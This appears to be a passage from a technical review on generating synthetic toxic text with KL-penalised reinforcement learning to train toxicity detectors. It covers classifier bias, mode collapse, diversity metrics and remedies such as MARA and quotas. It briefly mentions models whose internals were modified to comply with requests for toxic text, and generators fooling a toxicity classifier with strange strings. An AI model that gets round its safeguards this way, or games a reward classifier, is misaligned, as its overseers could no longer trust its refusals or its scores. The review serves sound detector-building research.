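This damage can easily go unnoticed. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 harmless texts are in a minority dialect, and the classifier wrongly puts 30% of the dialect texts and 3% of the others above the toxicity threshold. If those are removed, 70 dialect texts and 873 others remain. The dialect's share falls by about a quarter, from 10% to 7.4%, yet the KL divergence is only 0.06 nats, so a KL penalty would hardly change. Reading the output wouldn't reveal the loss either, because a reader can spot a toxic text that was wrongly passed but can't see the harmless texts that are missing.

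Sentence-level rewards used by Wu and colleagues lowered perplexity along with toxicity, so fluency need not suffer as much. The unequal treatment of groups is harder to fix because it comes from the classifier. A 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues described large differences in Perspective's scores between languages, so a toxicity threshold could remove an insult in English and let the same insult through in Hindi.

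A project that generates text within a toxicity band can make two errors with harmless texts that name a minority. It wrongly accepts them if the classifier's scores fall within the band, and wrongly rejects them if the scores exceed the ceiling. Counting false passes reveals only the first error. To detect the second, the project can measure the perplexity of human-written texts by and about each group under both the reference model and the trained generator. If perplexity rises much more for one group than for the others, the generator has become less likely to produce that group's language.

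## How optimisation narrows the variety of the text

A dataset can pass every check on toxicity and fluency and still be of little use for training a detector because it consists of a few insults repeated thousands of times. Reinforcement learning can cause this kind of mode collapse if the reward favours a few kinds of text, or if training reinforces whichever passing texts the generator produces first. The generator may also have been repetitive before reinforcement learning began.

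### Wording, meaning and coverage

Variety of wording is the easiest kind of variety to measure. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) in a collection by the total number of n-grams. "The bus was late" and "the bus was full" contain six two-word runs, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 4/6, or 0.67. Common phrases recur as a collection grows, which lowers the figure, so only samples of the same size are comparable.

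Self-BLEU averages how much each text overlaps with all the others, so a high value means little variety. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) notes that a second measure has the same name but compares each output with its own input. A project that generates paraphrases could use both, since the second would show how much was copied from the input.

Measuring variety of meaning requires a model that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close to each other. The usual measure is the average distance between pairs of embeddings, often 1 minus their cosine similarity.

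Coverage is the spread over types of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and over the groups or people targeted. It requires somebody, or a classifier, to label each text. If *p*ᵢ is the share of texts in category *i*, the effective number of categories is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Four equally common types give 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give only 2.6.

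A collection can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as three invented examples show:

| Collection of 100 texts | Wording | Meaning | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accusation against one group, reworded 100 times | Varied | Narrow | Narrow |
| One sentence with ten groups and ten accusations swapped in | Narrow | Fairly narrow | Broad |
| Insults about 100 different subjects, all aimed at individuals | Varied | Varied | Narrow |

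Real measurements disagree in the same way. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trained a small chat model with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Variety of wording, measured by a length-adjusted version of distinct-n, rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. Anyone who checked only the wording would have concluded that training made the model more varied.

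*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that RLHF models can produce many different n-grams and still repeat long passages. Among many sampled continuations of one prompt, an average of a quarter shared at least one 25-gram, which is about a sentence long. Averages over a whole collection can hide this repetition, so project teams should also check for long shared passages.

### When the reward itself favours a few kinds of text

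The ideal result of KL-penalised training multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(reward/β). For any two texts, this gives

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

GX-Chen and colleagues use this ratio to argue that narrow output is often the correct solution to the problem researchers set, so better algorithms, more data or more computing power would not prevent it. Their argument covers three situations.

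In the first case, the reference model writes two kinds of text equally often, but their rewards differ. If the reward is the raw toxicity score, the two kinds score 0.95 and 0.85, and β is 0.02, then optimisation makes the first kind e⁵ (about 148) times as common as the second. Few readers could tell which of the two was more toxic. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio is above 10⁴³. A step reward with a floor below both scores rewards both kinds equally, so they stay equally common.

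In the second case, the rewards are equal but the reference model produces one kind of text more often. The ideal generator then keeps the reference model's ratio, whatever β is. If the reference model produces 15 blunt insults for every veiled one, and both kinds pass the floor, the ideal generator also produces them at 15 to 1.

When both differ, β decides. Suppose blunt insults score 0.95 and veiled ones 0.75, and the reference model writes the veiled kind ten times as often (invented figures). The two kinds become equally common when

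$$\beta = \frac{0.95 - 0.75}{\ln 10} \approx 0.087$$

Above this value, most of the insults are veiled. At a β of 0.05, blunt insults outnumber veiled ones by 5.5 to 1, and at 0.02 by about 2,200 to 1. A small change in β can therefore replace one kind of toxicity with another without changing the pass rate.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the ideal generator gives every text a probability above zero, provided the reference model does. This is of little practical use, since a text with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in any dataset.

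The claim by GX-Chen and colleagues is also weaker than their title suggests, at least for a toxicity floor. They count an outcome as diverse only if every high-reward text has a high probability, so a step reward fails whenever the reference model strongly favours some passing texts over others. But a step reward leaves the passing texts exactly as varied as rejection sampling would, so it preserves an existing imbalance without making it worse. Selecting toxic text need not reduce variety either, since the stories that Kim and colleagues kept for their high toxicity were slightly more varied than ordinary output.

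Some researchers have recommended reversing the direction of the KL divergence for variety, but this does not solve the problem. Although it changes the formula for the ideal generator, texts with equal rewards still keep their original proportions.

### Texts that training finds first

Training can narrow the output further than the theoretical optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended with a single answer, usually the 1 that the original model preferred. The theoretical optimum would have kept the original model's proportions, so the training process must have caused some of the narrowing, unless the original model hardly ever answered 2.

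Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse a simplified learner that chooses directly between outcomes and follows the gradient of the average reward. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i* and *a*ᵢ its advantage over the average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

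Two outcomes with the same reward have the same advantage, but the learner samples the more common one more often, so it gets a larger update. This makes it more common still and widens the gap between the two.

We can solve the equation for an invented case in which 10% of texts are common insults that pass, 5% are rarer insults that pass, and 85% fail. A text that passes gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0.

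| Pass rate | Common insults | Rarer insults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, before training | 10% | 5% | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 79% | 11% | 7 to 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 22 to 1 |

Rejection sampling would have kept the ratio at 2 to 1. Most of the narrowing in this example happens after the pass rate reaches 90%, which is another reason to stop training there and filter out the remaining failures.

Such collapse is not inevitable under every algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues say it is. A learner that followed the natural gradient, which adjusts each update for its effect on the output probabilities, would preserve the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded outcomes. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and in the simplified model it would eventually bring the ratio back to 2 to 1, though a real run may stop long before then. Language models are more complicated still,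 because an update that favours one insult also changes the probability of similar ones.

Measurements on language models show that variety falls during training. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the first word became steadily more predictable during training, and variety in meaning and style declined. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) used self-BLEU and distinct-1 to compare three approaches. Plain reinforcement learning reduced variety significantly. Adding a KL penalty limited the drift from the original model, but variety still dropped. The distributional method of Khalifa and colleagues, which lowers a text's weight once the model writes it too often, maintained variety.

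### Narrow text without reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety, according to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025). Toxic text can be repetitive even when nobody has trained the model to write it, as Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) found in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, a study that used no reinforcement learning.

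The researchers studied detoxification, which means rewriting a toxic text politely without changing what it says. A model learns to do this from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models could write the toxic sentences. They used five models: Llama 3 with 8 billion and about 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 8 billion and 32 billion, and Cogito v1 with 8 billion. The internal activity of all five had been modified so that they would comply with requests for toxic text.

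Each model generated toxic versions of neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset of human-written pairs, and of negative film reviews from SST-2, a sentiment dataset. The researchers chose sampling settings to increase variety. They then trained the same detoxification model, BART-large, on each of the ten synthetic datasets and on the human pairs, and tested every version on human-written ParaDetox examples. The joint score combines measures of toxicity removal, fluency and how well the meaning is preserved. The losses in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

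| Toxic half of the training pairs | Joint score | Loss compared with human data |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.481 | |
| Generated from ParaDetox | 0.428 to 0.459 | 5% to 11% |
| Generated from SST-2 | 0.322 to 0.362 | 25% to 33% |

The headline loss of "up to 30%" therefore applies only to the film reviews. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 preferred the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of non-tied cases. The paper calls this comparison a human evaluation, although a language model judged the outputs.

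Pletenev and colleagues identify a small, repetitive vocabulary of insults as the root cause. The human data contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic datasets contained between 293 and 386. The larger Qwen3 model used its most common swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

There is only weak evidence that the repetition caused the losses. The SST-2 datasets mostly contained more distinct insults than the ParaDetox ones, yet gave much worse results. Pletenev and colleagues attribute most of that drop to lost meaning, because making an already negative review toxic often changed what it said. Among the five ParaDetox datasets, the number of distinct insults is almost uncorrelated with the joint score, and the best dataset, from Cogito, had only 310.

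The raw counts also exaggerate how uneven the vocabulary was, because they depend on the total number of insults a model wrote. The most common insult accounts for 42% of all uses of the top five in the human data, 41% for the smaller Llama model and 56% for Qwen3. By this rough measure, only Qwen3 was more repetitive than people.

The study is still relevant to reinforcement learning because a step reward cannot correct a narrow reference model. A project can find out where narrowing occurs by comparing equal-sized samples of human toxic comments, passing texts from the reference model, and passing texts from the trained generator. If the reference model's texts are already much less varied than the human comments, changing the reward penalty will not help much. If the trained generator's texts are less varied than the reference model's, the reward or the training is responsible.

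### Variety in ToxiLab and ToxiGAN

Two projects tried to increase variety and measured the effect on detectors. In ToxiLab, Hui and colleagues compared six open language models as sources of harmful text in five categories. Without further training, the models' output lacked variety and was often too blunt. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral, one of the two best models, either on one category or on a mixture of hate speech, violence and sexual content. They removed duplicates and trained small classifiers on the results.

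| Source of synthetic text | F1 for hate speech | F1 for sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral without fine-tuning | 0.608 | 0.534 |
| Best version fine-tuned on one category | 0.590 | 0.755 |
| Fine-tuned on the mixture, five passes through the data | 0.672 | 0.835 |
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.628 |

Mixing categories helped in both cases. For violence, the gain over Mistral without fine-tuning was small, from 0.700 to 0.713. For self-harm, which was not in the mixture, F1 fell from 0.560 to 0.541. These results suggest that broader training data helps mainly in the categories it includes. The main comparisons don't include a classifier trained only on human-written text, so they can't show whether any of the synthetic text was worth adding. Hui and colleagues also saw more repetition after longer fine-tuning.

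Their figures on duplicates measure variety more directly. In the runs without fine-tuning, between 1.6% and 13.4% of harmful texts were duplicates, compared with 1.1% to 4.8% of harmless ones. Of two runs listed with the same settings, one had 86 duplicates among 1,454 hateful texts, and the other had 390 among 2,917, which is more than four times as many duplicates in about twice as many texts.

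This is roughly what would happen if the model drew at random from a fixed pool of *N* equally likely texts, in which case *n* draws give on average

$$N\left(1-e^{-n/N}\right)$$

different ones. The two runs imply a pool of about 12,000 and 10,000 texts. The real number must be larger, because some texts are likelier than others, but the estimate is a cheap warning. With a pool of 10,000, a project that generated 20,000 texts would get only about 8,600 different ones.

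ToxiGAN, by Li and colleagues, addressed coverage by giving each type of toxicity its own small generator. Training alternated between two kinds of round. The first pushed each generator away from neutral sentences written by a language model, which should keep the output toxic. The second pushed it towards text that a discriminator took for real examples of its type, which should keep the output realistic.

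The researchers tested the method on four hate-speech datasets by replacing half of the training data with generated or repeated text. The table gives the average F1 on the hate class, in percent.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real data only | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| With repeated toxic comments | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| With back-translated comments | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| With texts written by Mistral from five examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
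| With ToxiGAN texts | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| With the real toxic comments restored | 46.4 | 48.8 |

ToxiGAN raised the scores of the detectors trained on half the data by 2.7 and 2.0 points, but it beat the best alternative in the table by only 1.1 and 0.5 points. Without the neutral sentences and the rounds that used them, the averages fell to 44.3 and 47.0.

The gains may come from better variety, but they don't prove that variety improved. Using separate generators guarantees that every type appears, but each generator could still keep repeating a few sentences. Toxic texts can also move away from neutral text without moving away from each other, so they could all end up similar. Li and colleagues support their claim about variety mainly with detector scores and a two-dimensional plot of embeddings. Counting repeated phrases within each type would have been a better test.

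### Remedies and their costs

**A larger β** reduces the advantage of the highest-scoring texts, but also that of toxic texts over polite ones. With the raw score as the reward, the ideal generator multiplies the original ratios as follows:

| β | Score of 0.95 against 0.85 | Score of 0.95 against 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 148 | about 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | about 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

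If the reference model writes a hundred polite texts for each one scoring 0.95 for toxicity, a β of 0.1 still makes the toxic texts far more common than the polite ones. At a β of 0.5, polite texts outnumber toxic ones by about 18 to 1. With a step reward, a larger β lowers the pass rate without making the ideal mix of passing texts more varied, though it may slow the runaway growth during training.

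**An entropy bonus** rewards the generator for spreading its probability over more texts. If η is the weight of the bonus, the ideal generator becomes

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\right)$$

The bonus raises the relative probability of unlikely text, whether that text is useful variety or noise. With η equal to β, a probability ratio of 15 to 1 in the reference model shrinks to about 4 to 1, which helps rare kinds of insult. But a garbled text that was a million times less likely than a normal one becomes only a thousand times less likely, and there are far more ways to garble a sentence than to write a good one.

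**Novelty bonuses** reward a text for differing from others. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports more variety in both wording and meaning than ordinary RLHF, at about the same quality. The result depends on how the project defines a difference. If the bonus counts new n-grams, the generator can earn it by using synonyms. A language model could judge meaning instead, but *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes that as too slow for use during training and uses a smaller trained classifier, which the generator can also learn to exploit.

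**Raising the reward of rare passing texts** is the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose. Their method, MARA, chooses a passing text *z* that the reference model finds likely, and gives every other passing text *y* the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\bigl(\log p_0(z) - \log p_0(y)\bigr)$$

The method needs a threshold for what counts as good, and a toxicity floor would serve as one. The extra reward exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so in the ideal result all texts that pass the threshold are equally likely. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs learned to write both about equally often.

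On the chat task, the better of two versions of MARA raised the adjusted distinct-n to 0.568, compared with 0.514 for the same algorithm without MARA. Variety of meaning hardly changed, at 0.193 compared with 0.192, and stayed below the original model's 0.220. MARA is also risky for toxic text. If a strange string of words fools the classifier, the KL penalty would normally discourage it, mainly because the reference model would almost never write it, but MARA removes that effect. A project would need to test fluency separately before granting the extra reward.

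Sampling in proportion to reward avoids the winner-takes-all outcome by changing the objective. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the outcome appears in the batch. Suppose a batch of 64 texts contains 48 insults and 4 threats, all of which pass and have the same initial reward. Their frequencies are 0.75 and 0.0625, so after the division a threat receives a reward 12 times as large as an insult does. On a two-dimensional test grid with several equally good solutions, the method reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

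Applying this to free text requires sorting the texts into categories first, because nearly every sentence in a batch is unique. If each sentence counted as its own outcome, all frequencies would be equal and the division would have no effect. With categories, however, a text wrongly placed in a rare one receives a very large reward. The theory also requires rewards of zero or more, which rules out AugmenToxic's −10. If the raw score were the reward, each polite text would keep a small share of the output, and there are so many polite texts that they could still dominate it. A reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing would avoid both the negative reward and the dominance of polite texts.

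Among other proposals, *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) changes the reward, and *SAGE* (2026) changes the reference distribution used in the KL penalty. Both are aimed at reasoning tasks, however. An answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so it is easier to encourage unusual answers safely there than when acceptance depends on a fallible classifier.

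Quotas per category address coverage directly, without changing the training. The team sets a quota for each type of toxicity and each targeted group, then generates texts until every quota is full. The number of texts it must generate depends on the rarest category. If four types make up 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of passing texts, collecting 1,000 of each takes about 50,000 passing texts, of which 46,000 go unused. A separate generator or set of prompts for the rare types would reduce this waste. Quotas also require reliable labels, and a quota for threats doesn't stop the threats from all sounding alike.

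**Removing near-duplicates** takes few resources and belongs in any project, but it can only reveal a shortage of variety, not fix it. Exact matching misses a text with one word changed, so the filter should compare n-grams or embeddings. A limit that is too loose leaves reworded copies in the data, while one that is too strict may discard one of two threats that differ only in their target, even though a detector needs examples of both. The filter should run before the data is divided into training and test sets, so that versions of one text don't end up in both. It would probably remove many of AugmenToxic's paraphrases, and the number left would be a more accurate measure of the yield.
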